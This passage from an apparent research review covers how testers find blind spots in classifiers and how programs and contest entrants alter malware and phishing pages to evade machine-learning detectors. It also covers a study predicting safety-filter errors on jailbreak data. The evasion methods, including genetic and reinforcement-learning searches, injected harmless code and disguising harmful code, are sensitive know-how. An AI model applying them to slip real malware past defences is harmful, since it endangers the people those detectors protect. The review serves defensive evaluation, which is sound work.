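Equal allocation gives each group 10 labels. The bandit formula gives A 18 labels, B 7 and C 5 if the rates observed in each group match the true ones. Under the coverage rule, if one miss explains its whole group and nothing outside it, the program leaves a group after its first miss. On average this takes about two labels in A and five in B, which leaves about 23 for C.

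| Rule | Labels in A, B and C | Misses expected | Chance of a miss from all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 10, 10, 10 | 8.5 | 36% |
| Bandit | 18, 7, 5 | about 12 | 18% |
| Coverage (simplified) | about 2, about 5, up to the rest | at most 3 | 69% |

The bandit finds the most misses but is the least likely to reveal the problem in group C. The coverage rule usually reveals it, but gives the firm only one example from each group, which is too few for a good estimate of how often the filter fails there. In Bansal and Weld's full version of the rule, similarity falls off gradually, so a second miss from a large and varied group would still have some value.

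Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found a fault in the coverage measure when they repeated the comparison on Bansal and Weld's data. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each collection and allowed 100 labels per sample. On all four collections, a program that simply labelled the least certain items in the pool, those just above τ, achieved more coverage than the coverage search. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the measure counting the confidence of the items near an error, not the confidence of the error itself. A search can therefore score well by collecting many easy errors just above τ.

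They also question whether a confident error is always a sign of a blind spot. If a model is 65% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 35 should be wrong. Thirty-five errors would therefore show only that the confidence was accurate, while 60 would show overconfidence. To measure this, they divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. A ratio well above 1 points to a real weakness if the scores are meant as probabilities, which is not true of every detector.

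Their own search looks for overconfident errors spread widely over the pool. On the film sentences, where the models were most overconfident just above the cut-off, it did about as well as the bandit, the coverage search and the least-certain rule. It usually did best on the book reviews and the pictures. On the pictures, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-certain rule. The ratio favours a method designed to find overconfidence, but the comparison suggests that the bandit's advantage over a very simple rule is less reliable than the original experiments implied.

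### Clustering errors that already have labels

A firm may also hold labelled data from earlier tests or incident reports. It then knows which verdicts were wrong and can look for what they have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery, and a slice is much the same as a blind spot. *Domino* (2022) defines the task as finding these slices, given a trained model and a labelled dataset. The data should be new to the model. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few errors there reveal little about how it will do on other inputs.

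Most of these methods use a model's internal representations. As a neural network processes an image, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, and images that it treats alike tend to get similar lists. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which compresses each list to two numbers so that every image becomes a point on a plane. PlaneSpot adds the model's confidence as a third number, clusters the points, and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. Other methods differ mainly in where the lists come from. Spotlight also takes them from the tested model, Barlow from a model trained to resist adversarial examples, and Domino from CLIP, a separate model trained on images with captions.

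Testing whether such methods work requires a model whose blind spots are all known. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to produce such models. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a model to detect whether a picture contains a square. To plant a blind spot, it mislabels every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained models were about 99% accurate outside the planted blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

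The researchers made 100 such models with one to three blind spots each, and let every method return up to ten groups. A group matched a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures belonged to it, and a method counted as finding the blind spot if the matching groups together covered at least 80% of it. Plumb and colleagues then planted blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in models trained on photographs from COCO, a large public collection. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for these models because the task was harder.

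| Method | Blind spots found, synthetic pictures | Returned groups that were false, synthetic pictures | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

So even the best method missed half of the planted blind spots in photographs, under the easier standard. The table omits false groups for photographs because those models may also have natural blind spots, so a group that looks false may be real. All the methods did worse as the number of blind spots grew, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, which is a concern because a detector may well have many of them. Plumb and colleagues caution that blind spots planted with wrong labels may differ from those that arise naturally.

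A newer method, *CB-SLICE* (2026), recovered known error groups more accurately than earlier methods on nearly every benchmark in its comparison. It works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as "striped", and then base their final prediction on them. The comparison included only the ten most typical examples in each group, so it does not measure how much of a blind spot the method covered.

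A group of errors can make a model's failure look broader than it is. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method groups the other 10% together, the model is wrong on every picture in the group, and the tester may conclude that it fails on all pictures of zebras with people. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) showed groups like these to people and found that a description could fit most of a group even though the model did not do badly on everything that matched it. Different people also described the same group differently. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered groups as hypotheses, which a tester should check by gathering all the examples that fit the description and measuring the error rate on them.

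### Spam, toxic comments and chatbot filters

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), researchers have developed the clustering methods mainly on images and a few narrow language tasks. Work on harmful text and security data is more recent and has had mixed results.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the labeling needed to identify groups within a collection of toxic and harmless comments. Their program showed an annotator one comment at a time and asked whether it belonged to a given group. A few hundred answers were enough to identify comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, were much harder to identify, and in some tests 1,000 answers brought little improvement. Unlike comments about one religion, comments that people disagree with may have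 no words in common. Because the researchers chose the groups beforehand, the experiment shows how few answers a tester needs to map a suspected blind spot, but not whether the program would find one that nobody suspected.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, looked for errors by spam and phishing detectors by examining the reasons for their verdicts. They calculated how much each word or other feature pushed a message towards "spam" or "legitimate", combined these features into topics, and built a typical profile for each kind of correct verdict. If a message's topics are far from the profile for its verdict, the verdict is probably wrong. With one of their detectors, the method ranked a false alarm as more suspicious than a correctly flagged message about 98% of the time. It was weaker on misses, where the detector's own uncertainty usually worked better. The researchers suggest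 that many misses contain no strong sign of spam. Confident misses remain hard to find, because the detector's uncertainty doesn't flag them either.

Sometimes nobody is allowed to read the pool, because many AI services promise customers that staff will not inspect their prompts. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a second model could predict which verdicts of a safety filter were wrong. They used three filters and 13 public datasets that included harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions. For each test they held out one dataset and gave GPT-5.4, a general language model, ten labelled examples from the others.

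The weakest filter, Granite Guardian, was right on 58% of inputs, averaged over the datasets. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts as right or wrong and caught 72% of its errors. For Qwen3Guard, the best version improved on trusting the filter by an average of 11 percentage points, but results were better on only 6 of the 13 datasets. GPT-5.4 may just be a better detector than the filters it was checking, which would fit the smaller gain for stronger filters. Faulkner and colleagues also found errors that several of their predictors all missed, so a second model can miss the same errors as the first.

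A search for malware that a scanner has passed as harmless needs to group malicious and harmless files together. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) notes that researchers usually cluster malicious files only with one another. Including harmless files makes the task harder because they are so varied, and there has been little comparison of methods on large public collections.

### What the pool leaves out

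Like the participants in CATS4ML, a tester who uses any of these methods can find only the errors that the collection contains. The collection does not include disguises that no attacker has tried yet, so a search that finds no errors is evidence only about the collection. To find other errors, a tester has to make new inputs, by hand or with a program.

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave workers real items from a pool, each with a rule such as "white animals are cats". If an item was not already an error, the worker edited it so that its correct label changed while the rule still applied. On film reviews, food reviews and text messages classified as spam or non-spam, this method achieved 32% to 69% more utility than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit. Original and edited items each accounted for a substantial share of the errors. Choosing the rules at random worked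 about as well as choosing them with a bandit, so the gain seems to have come mostly from the workers' edits and the rules that guided them.

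## How do programs construct inputs that a detector misses?

Vandenhof and Law's workers could quickly tell whether an edited film review still made sense, but every edit took a person's time. A program can make thousands of edits an hour, but it needs a rule for choosing the next edit and a way to check that the result is still harmful. Most of the research concerns malware, where defenders have used machine learning for more than two decades and attackers have strong reasons to evade it.

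### The search problem

Let *f*(*x*) be the score that a detector gives to a harmful input *x*, and let θ be the threshold, so that the detector flags anything that scores θ or more. The program starts with an *x* that the detector flags and looks for an altered version *z* that meets three conditions:

- *f*(*z*) < θ
- *z* still does or means what *x* did
- the program has made at most *k* changes and at most *Q* queries

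*PhantomCall* (2026), which presents a search for Windows malware that detectors miss, defines the problem in much the same way but adds the goal of reaching the lowest possible score. The evasion rate is the share of harmful inputs for which the program succeeds. It means little without the query budget, because a program that fails within 20 queries may succeed within 2,000.

The search's stopping rule also affects how far the altered file ends up from the detector's threshold. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) ran two versions of their search. One stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold, so the file only narrowly evaded detection. The other continued until the file scored well inside the range of harmless files, so the detector misclassified it with high confidence.

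A small example shows how such a search works. Suppose a detector computes

score = 0.9*a* + 0.6*b* − 0.5*c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* count how often three features occur in a file, and the threshold is 1. The program may add features but not remove them, since removing something could break the harmful behaviour. A file with the counts (1, 1, 0) scores 1.5, so the detector flags it. One unit of *c* brings the score to exactly 1, which is still too high. A second unit brings it to 0.5, and the detector passes the file, although the evidence of harm in *a* and *b* is all still there.

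The weakness is the negative weight on *c*. A training algorithm may produce such a weight because *c* is common in harmless files, but an adversary can add *c* to any file. If every feature that an adversary can add had a weight of zero or more, no addition could lower the score. But without the negative weight, a harmless file with the counts (1, 1, 2) would score 1.5 instead of 0.5 and cause a false alarm.

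How quickly a program finds this weakness depends on its access. With white-box access, it can read the three weights and identify *c* immediately. With score-only access, it can add one unit of each feature in turn, and the scores of 2.4, 2.1 and 1.0 identify *c* after three queries. With label-only access, the detector labels all three of these inputs "harmful", so the program doesn't learn which feature to pursue. It may then have to try all six ways to add two units, only one of which works, for a total of nine queries. That is still a small number, but with 10,000 features there would be about 50 million ways to add two units, and a program with label-only access would need a better method than trying them in order.

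### From a list of numbers to a working file

The example changes numbers, but an attacker has to change a file. Detectors of this kind first turn each file into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Drebin, an Android malware detector from 2014 that researchers still use as a test target, records whether an app contains each of thousands of items, such as the permissions it asks for and the web addresses in its code. A tester can edit the vector, which is called working in feature space, or edit the app itself, which Pierazzi and colleagues call working in the problem space.

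With photographs, the difference between a vector and the input it describes hardly matters, because a program can set every pixel to any value. With software, there is no general way to turn a vector back into a file. Some vectors describe apps that cannot exist, and adding one item often means adding others that it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features. If the planned change to the vector *x* is δ, the finished file will have the vector *x* + δ + η, where η stands for the side effects. These side effects can raise or lower the detector's score.

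In the example above, suppose the only available software containing *c* also contains *b*. Adding that software to the file raises the score by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the detector rates the file as slightly more harmful. The detector has an obvious weakness in feature space, but this tester cannot exploit it.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working file can evade the detector only if some feature vector within the permitted changes would also evade it. A developer can therefore search feature space first, which takes little computation, and skip building files if it is certain that no such vector exists. An evasive vector does not guarantee an evasive file in general, but they prove that it does if the tester can change any feature by any amount without side effects, which is roughly the case with pixels.

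They also list what a tester should specify before starting: which changes the program may make, which tests an altered input must pass to count as doing the same thing, whether it would look normal to a person inspecting it, and whether it would survive routine clean-up, such as removing unused code. The list applies beyond software. In a study of text filters that they describe, the program swapped words for others of similar meaning, and human readers judged the results. The clean-up condition helps to distinguish deep weaknesses from shallow ones. One earlier search found that detectors of malicious PDF files depended on an incidental formatting detail, which a developer could strip out before the detector runs.

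One search program used white-box access to the malware detector Drebin and a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It gathered pieces of harmless apps in advance and measured the side effects of each by putting it into a nearly empty app. It then added to the malware the pieces that would lower its score most. This took a few minutes per app on average, and every app the program managed to build evaded Drebin. Every app it built to evade a hardened version of Drebin also succeeded, even though that version spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

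The 100% figure excludes apps on which a software-analysis tool crashed during construction. Pierazzi and colleagues leave these apps out when judging the idea because they attribute the crashes to bugs in the tool. An estimate of how often an attacker would succeed with this program today should count them as failures.

### Checking that the altered file still works

Pierazzi and colleagues designed their additions not to affect what an app does, then checked that each altered app could be installed and started. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue that such checks overstate success, because the harmful part of an app often runs in the background and the app may open normally after that part has stopped working. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier methods of altering Android malware and concluded that none had reliably tested whether the malicious behaviour survived.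 They rated the share of apps still working as low for three of the ten, including the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, and as high for five. Although they were presenting a rival method, their objection to the tests does not depend on it.

One check runs the original and the altered app on a real phone, because some malware behaves differently on a simulated one. A program goes through the app's screens in the same order both times and records which security-sensitive system functions each version calls. The altered app fails if it crashes or doesn't make calls that the original made.

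This test is much stricter, but it cannot prove that two programs do the same thing. As Pierazzi and colleagues point out, no general procedure can decide that. "Valid" therefore always means "valid according to these tests". For example, if malware waits a month before doing anything, the two recordings will match whether or not the harmful part still works.

In sandbox runs for *PhantomCall*, between 86% and 97% of the evasive files tested kept their original behaviour, depending on the detector and the threshold. If a program gets 90% of files past a detector and 90% of those still work, its real evasion rate is 81%.

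### Searching with the weights or the scores

With white-box access, a program can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. In the three-feature example, the gradient consists of the weights (0.9, 0.6, −0.5). In a neural network, the gradient depends on the input, so the program has to recalculate it as it changes the input.

The gradient is calculated over features, but the program has to choose among edits. Scano and colleagues connect the two with a table that has a row for each feature and a column for each edit. An entry is +1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. Multiplying the weights by this table gives the effect of each edit, including its side effects. In their example of a detector with three features, the edit that hides the most incriminating feature also adds another suspicious one.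 The two effects cancel, so that edit has a value of 0, while a less obvious edit has a value of −0.5. For a detector that adds up weighted features, the program takes the edits with the largest effects. For other detectors, it applies a few edits at a time and recalculates.

Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that working out side effects exactly in advance is generally infeasible for software. Scano and colleagues found that simple text matching was enough to fill in the table for Drebin, which is an easy case because its features are mostly names and addresses that appear in the app.

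Many programs that can see a detector's scores but not its weights use a genetic search. The program generates random combinations of edits, submits each altered file and records the score. It keeps the combinations with the lowest scores, changes some of their edits at random, mixes them with one another and repeats until a file passes or the budget runs out. GAMMA (Genetic Adversarial Machine learning Malware Attack) uses this method to choose what to add to Windows malware. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report that its developers tested it on 200 files with VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through dozens of antivirus scanners. The average number of scanners that flagged a file fell from about 47 to about 35. When Košťál and Jureček ran GAMMA on one of their own collections, its additions made the files grow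 by more than 1,000% on average, which anyone who compared them with the originals would notice.

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck, because two edits may together lower the detector's score even though each alone would raise it. The search in *PhantomCall* therefore sometimes accepts a change that raises the score, but less often as the search goes on. Its best version evaded three research detectors in 85% to 100% of cases, with thresholds set so that the detectors flag 0.1% or 1% of harmless files. Against two of the three, most of the successful files differed from the originals at a single point in the program.

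### Explaining the score first

In explanation-guided testing, a tester can save queries by first finding out which features the score depends on. In the text study that Pierazzi and colleagues describe, the program had no access to the model's weights, so it removed each word in turn and measured that word's importance by the change in score. It then concentrated its edits on the important words. The score-only search in *DroidBreaker* similarly uses six queries to find out which categories of app components affect the score, and drops the edits that have no effect.

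Explanations are also useful after a search has succeeded. Once a file has passed the detector, MAB-Malware, another program that Košťál and Jureček describe, reduces the changes to the smallest set it can find that still gets the file through. A developer can learn much more from this set than from the full list, most of which may not have affected the result. Making fewer changes also makes it less likely that the file is broken.

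An explanation applies to the detector it came from, so its ranking of features may be wrong if a tester uses it to attack a different detector.

### Learning from earlier files

Reinforcement learning trains a program on many files so that it can use what worked on them when it modifies a new one, whereas a genetic search starts from scratch with each file. At each step, the program chooses a change based on the file's current state, and it receives a reward when the detector fails to flag the modified file. Over thousands of attempts, it learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the next change for any state.

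Hyrum Anderson and colleagues introduced this approach to malware with Gym-malware in 2018. According to Košťál and Jureček, 10% to 24% of 200 new files, depending on the collection, evaded a research detector after the trained policy altered them. Random changes succeeded only about two percentage points less often. In one collection, a median of 54 of 65 VirusTotal scanners flagged the original files, compared with 26 after the policy's changes and only 16 after random changes.

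A later program, AMG, had the same problem. Its policy evaded EMBER, the research detector for Windows files that it trained against, 54% of the time, but evaded commercial scanners only 2% of the time on average. Random changes evaded the commercial scanners 12% of the time. In both cases the policy seems to have learned the peculiarities of one detector. Readers can't tell what the learning contributed unless the tester also reports the results of a random search.

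### REPLICANT: a policy that needs only verdicts

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of learned policies so far, includes a random search. It trained policies to evade Android detectors that return only a verdict. Because a verdict carries so little information, the tester first trains the policy against a stand-in detector, which is itself trained on separate data. The policy is then allowed up to 20 queries per app against the real target.

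At each step, the policy either submits the app to the detector or adds one of up to several thousand pieces of harmless software to it. It receives a large reward for getting past the detector and a small penalty for each addition and each failed submission. The penalties therefore encourage the policy to submit early, but not so early that it wastes queries.

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained seven types of detector with each of three feature sets and on data from each of two years, which makes 42 combinations. They paired each combination as stand-in with each as target, for 1,764 pairings, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The main tests used malware from the year after the target's training data.

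The experiments compared REPLICANT with three earlier Android searches and a random search. APG is the greedy search of Pierazzi and colleagues. AdvDroidZero searches a tree of possible changes, and EvadeDroid tries random changes and keeps those that lower the score. All of them could use scores from the stand-in but only verdicts from the target. In the "matched" columns below, the stand-in has the same design, features and training year as the target.

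| Search | Evasion rate, matched | Average queries, matched | Evasion rate, all pairings | Average queries, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 9.9 | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

REPLICANT clearly did best, but the test conditions favored it. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were designed to use the target's own scores, and here they had to use a stand-in's scores. Random search, which added pieces of harmless software without any plan, got 59.4% of the malware through, about three-quarters of REPLICANT's rate. These detectors are so easily misled by added harmless material that a tester needs little guidance in choosing what to add.

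McFadden and colleagues also adapted five learned searches for Windows malware to the same task. Two reached 73.2% and 71.2%, while the other three scored between 56.6% and 59.7%, about the same as random. One of those three guided its training with a ranking of the changes by their effect on the stand-in's score.

The results for single detectors show that relying on one search can be misleading. APG, which also ranks changes by their effect on the stand-in's score, evaded a simple weighted-sum detector 99.1% of the time in the matched setting. It evaded DRMD, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning, 25.2% of the time, and the random search did so 16.8% of the time. A developer who had tested DRMD with only these two searches would have thought it fairly robust, but REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time.

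A policy also evades the target more often than a finished file does when the stand-in is a poor match. McFadden and colleagues took files that REPLICANT had modified to evade the stand-in and submitted them unchanged to the target. Across all pairings, 43.3% of them passed, compared with 78.8% when the policy worked on the target directly. When the stand-in and target differed in design, features and training year, the rates were 41.3% and 73.0%. The policy's advantage comes from being able to add something else after a failure, whereas a finished file gets only one attempt. The policy needed up to three queries on average to overtake the finished files.

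The 78.8% evasion rate covers only malware that all seven detectors had caught in its original form. The detectors trained on 2021 data missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022 before anyone had altered it, so the evasion rate applies to the minority that they still recognised.

Detectors also become easier to evade as they age. REPLICANT's rate was 70.0% on malware from the target's training year, 89.4% on malware from two years later and 95.4% on malware from three years later. Over the same span, the random search's rate rose from 46.2% to 87.6%, so random additions did better against a three-year-old detector than REPLICANT did against a current one.

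McFadden and colleagues also ran the evaluation in feature space, calculating the verdicts from the known effect of each addition on the features. They assumed that additions of this kind leave an app's behaviour intact, but Scano and colleagues criticise such additions for often producing apps that fail to build or run. REPLICANT rules out combinations known to conflict, but if some of the resulting apps would not work, the rate of valid evasions is below 78.8%. McFadden and colleagues also point out that their rates depend on the changes available to the policy, and a better set of changes could raise them.

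### A dataset with a 98% evasion rate

Košťál and Jureček used programs like these to produce altered malware in bulk, partly to train future detectors. They ran five programs in six configurations on two public collections of Windows malware, one sorted by malware family and the other by type, and kept the best version of each file. This produced 44,347 altered files from the first collection and 33,596 from the second, with reported evasion rates against EMBER of 98.35% and 92.20%, respectively.

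| | Sorted by family | Sorted by type |
|---|---|---|
| Original files that EMBER flagged | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Of these, files that passed after alteration | 18,441 | 23,239 |
| Evasion rate | 98.35% | 92.20% |

The counts confirm the rates, but the rates cover only the files that EMBER flagged in their original form, which were 42% of the family collection. Alteration made some of the other files easier to detect, and EMBER flagged 3,001 that it had originally passed. For each file, the researchers mainly chose the version with the lowest EMBER score, so each rate measures how often at least one of six configurations succeeded, and any single program's rate may have been much lower.

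Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still worked, though they acknowledge that the programs, which are supposed to preserve a file's behaviour, sometimes produce faulty files. They also found that one program had returned the same output for different inputs in more than 2,000 cases and had returned some files unaltered. They removed these files, which can be found by comparing inputs with outputs. Files that look different but no longer run are harder to spot. Under the definition of evasion that requires a valid file, the true rates are unknown and can only be lower than those reported.

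The choice of detector, EMBER's 2018 model, also made evasion easier. Its successor, EMBER2024, flagged 97.6% of the original family collection, and the programs aimed at it produced relatively few files that evaded it.

### What the rates say about commercial products

The high rates above do not carry over to commercial antivirus software. Košťál and Jureček submitted altered files to VirusTotal and found that most of ten leading products resisted them fairly well, while some other scanners missed many of them. Programs that targeted EMBER generally did worse against commercial scanners than programs that targeted other detectors. Research detectors such as EMBER and Drebin examine a file without running it, while commercial products may also monitor what the file does or query the vendor's servers.

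Commercial products are not necessarily safe from this kind of search. Košťál and Jureček report that MalwareTotal's developers claim their newer learned search evaded two highly rated commercial products in 93% and 99% of cases, compared with 17% and 15% for GAMMA. As with DRMD, products that mostly resisted one program failed against another. Scano and colleagues report that altering Android apps roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal.

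VirusTotal's scanners may run with different settings from the versions that customers install, and without some of their defences, so a file that they miss may still be detected on a customer's computer. The number of scanners that flag a file is also a poor guide to whether a particular product detects it. When Gym-malware's policy cut the median from 54 scanners to 26, customers whose product was among the 26 were as well protected as before, but customers with one of the others may have had no protection.

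## Do people or programs find more?

Researchers have rarely tested people and programs against the same detector, so much of the evidence comes from a contest. Hyrum Anderson and another security researcher started the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition in 2019. Entrants received malware and tried to change it so that machine-learning detectors would miss it but it would still work. They could search by hand, by program or both. The competition ran four times up to 2022 and added phishing pages in 2021.

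### Malware in 2020

In 2020 the organisers added a contest for defenders. A detector qualified if it caught at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test set, flagged at most 1% of the harmless files and took no more than five seconds per file. Two teams sent valid entries, and the organisers added a baseline model that was trained on the EMBER data and that everyone could inspect. The two teams' detectors were secret and returned only verdicts. Attackers then received 50 Windows malware files that all three detectors caught. An altered file counted if it got past a detector and then behaved in a sandbox as the original had.

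CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), written by one of the organisers, reports that about 60 people registered and five of them got past at least one detector with files that still worked. The detectors checked files 5,654 times. If two entrants tied, the one who had used fewer queries won, and the organisers noticed that people submitted files more slowly and cautiously than the year before.

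Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, reached the maximum score two weeks before the end. In the last hours Ryan Reeves matched their score with fewer queries, and the organisers declared him the winner under the tie rule. One organiser then read Reeves's account of his method and discovered a bug in the competition's software, which the organiser had introduced while fixing a smaller one. For the last five days the system had accepted every file as working, including files that crashed. The corrected ranking put Ceschin and Botacin first.

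The winning defenders, Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), report in *Against All Odds* that their detector missed 23% of the valid evasive files, compared with 58% for a detector that Ceschin and Botacin had entered and 94% for the baseline. These percentages count only files that got past at least one of the three detectors, so they are not comparable with the evasion rates in other studies.

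Ceschin and Botacin got all 50 files past the winning detector. They disguised the harmful code so that a detector could not read it without running the file. Another entrant's hand-made method worked on 18% of the files. One entry used a genetic search, much like GAMMA's, to choose harmless content to add, but it had no success.

The defence explains much of this contrast. Quiring and colleagues expected attackers to add harmless content, so they built in checks for it and a model in which an added feature could only raise the score. They had little protection against disguised code, because the five-second limit had led them to leave out analysis of running files. The genetic search was therefore trying the one kind of change that the defenders had prepared for. Unlike a person, who can try a different kind of change when one fails, a program can make only the changes its designer gave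 it.

The winners also relied partly on programs. They tested their ideas on local models first, so they needed only 741 queries, about 15 per file. They also had an advantage because they had written one of the three detectors and could inspect the baseline. Quiring and colleagues say that the entries relied mostly on expertise and that few entrants attacked the learned model systematically. They expect more systematic querying as detectors improve.

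After the contest, the organiser uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, and on average 79% of the scanners flagged them. For the winners' versions, the average was 62%. He also ran the same ten original files through a ready-made utility program, without any search, and the average fell to 53%.

### Phishing pages and malware in 2021

Web pages are easier to edit than programs, and the organisers hoped a phishing track would attract more people. Under the rules in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), entrants received ten phishing pages and score-only access to seven detectors. They earned a point each time a page scored below 0.1 on a detector and still looked exactly the same in a browser, for a maximum of 70 points. Ties again went to the entrant with fewer queries, and a complete submission used 70 queries. Nine people or teams took part.

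| Final rank | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

The organisers' own testers needed about 5,000 queries for a perfect score, even with some inside knowledge. The entrant in last place sent so many queries that they must have used a program, and earned three points.

The winner was a team from the security company Kaspersky. *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* explains that the team first considered training copies of the detectors and attacking those. That would have taken far too many queries, because another entrant already had a perfect score with 343 queries. The team relied instead on what it calls domain expertise and pure chance. It submitted ordinary harmless pages to see how they scored, guessed what the detectors were reacting to, and tested each guess with a new page.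 One page contained almost nothing but the team's disguising code. Its scores were low, so the code could not be what gave the phishing pages away. The ideas for disguises came from real phishing pages that the team had seen in its work.

Reeves, who came third, combined insight with a systematic search. He devised a way to hide the phishing page inside a harmless one, then worked down a list of popular websites until he found one that hid it from all seven detectors.

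An entrant could earn a perfect score of 70 points by exploiting a single blind spot. The organisers expected any trick to work on all ten pages or on none, so they made the task harder by using increasingly restricted versions of one model instead of a wider variety of pages. According to CUJO AI, the published solutions shared their main ideas with one another and with the organisers' own.

Kaspersky also entered that year's malware track, with two data scientists and a security expert, and this time began with automation. The team trained a neural network on the EMBER data, used its gradients to choose which features to change, and built files with those changes. The altered files did well against several kinds of model the team had trained itself. Five of the six competition detectors still caught them, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change made it misclassify a file.

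The team then trained another model, measured which features affected its verdicts most, and looked by hand for ways to change those features. This mix of automated and manual work would have earned about 180 points, enough for second place, if all the files had worked. But the competition's testing system was having technical problems, so the team had checked its files on its own system. Some of them failed in the official sandbox, and the team finished sixth.

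The team also tested the detectors on some harmless programs. The detector that won the defenders' contest flagged most of them, although it had met the limit on false alarms on the organisers' hidden test set. Some of its resistance to attack may have come from flagging nearly everything unfamiliar.

### Phishing pages in 2022

For 2022 the organisers retrained the phishing detectors on the previous year's submissions. They also trained some detectors on the page as a browser assembles it, so that disguises the browser removes would no longer help. *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024) reports that when an entrant started from the 2021 solution, the approach that had earned perfect scores that year earned 20 points out of 80.

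Gao and colleagues then combined harmful and harmless content in a different way, which got all ten pages past four of the eight detectors. Next, they tried the harmless parts of nine other popular websites on one page. The parts from one website got the page past all eight detectors. When they used those parts for all ten pages, 67 of the 80 scores fell below the threshold by their count, but four of the pages no longer looked the same as the originals. They finished third with 46 points. Despite this success by hand, they conclude that human guesswork may be an inefficient way to examine a detector, and they recommend programs that apply many evasion techniques systematically.

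The tie rule of earlier years had disadvantaged programs, since most of them need many queries. In 2022 the organisers stopped limiting or counting queries. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that entrants sent 78,214 requests to the phishing detectors, but the winner was not the person who sent the most. A new track, in which entrants altered photographs of celebrities to fool a face-recognition model, received 891,640 requests, and the person who sent the most did win. The organisers draw no conclusion from this, but large numbers of queries may help most with photographs, where a program can adjust any pixel slightly and see whether the score improves, whereas with a web page an entrant first needs an idea about what to change.

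In the entries described here, people working by hand or with some help from programs did better than programs alone. This comparison is loose because nobody assigned entrants to a method, the more successful entrants were more likely to publish an account, and the competition counted points, not blind spots. The competition also lasted only a few weeks each year, and a firm that tests a new version of its detector every week may get more from a search it can easily repeat.

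### Language models in place of people

The Kaspersky team's manual work included reasoning about why a detector had failed, which a language model can also attempt. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) gave the same work to 168 paid participants and to GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI.

The researchers tested BERT and Llama 2 on judging whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences meant the same, and whether a text contained the answer to a question. A program first swapped words or characters to produce more confident errors, using Lakkaraju and colleagues' cut-off of 0.65. The participant or GPT-3.5 then compared an original text with its altered version, wrote a hypothesis about why the model had failed, and suggested a different weakness that the model might have. They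 then wrote new examples to fit these descriptions, and the researchers retrained the model with the examples, which made up 2% of the training data.

Confident errors on altered test texts fell by an average of 22.37% with GPT-3.5's examples and 15.78% with the participants' examples. Correcting the labels of known errors and retraining on the corrected examples reduced them by only 11.10% for BERT and 7.08% for Llama 2. GPT-3.5's work cost $46, while the participants' work cost $1,072 at a wage of $12 an hour.

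The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The error counts that Lippmann and colleagues publish give these reductions when both models and both kinds of alteration have equal weight:

| Task | Participants' examples | GPT-3.5's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 44% | 28% |
| Is the film review positive? | 19% | 24% |
| Does the text answer the question? | 3% | 19% |
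| Average of the three | 22% | 23% |

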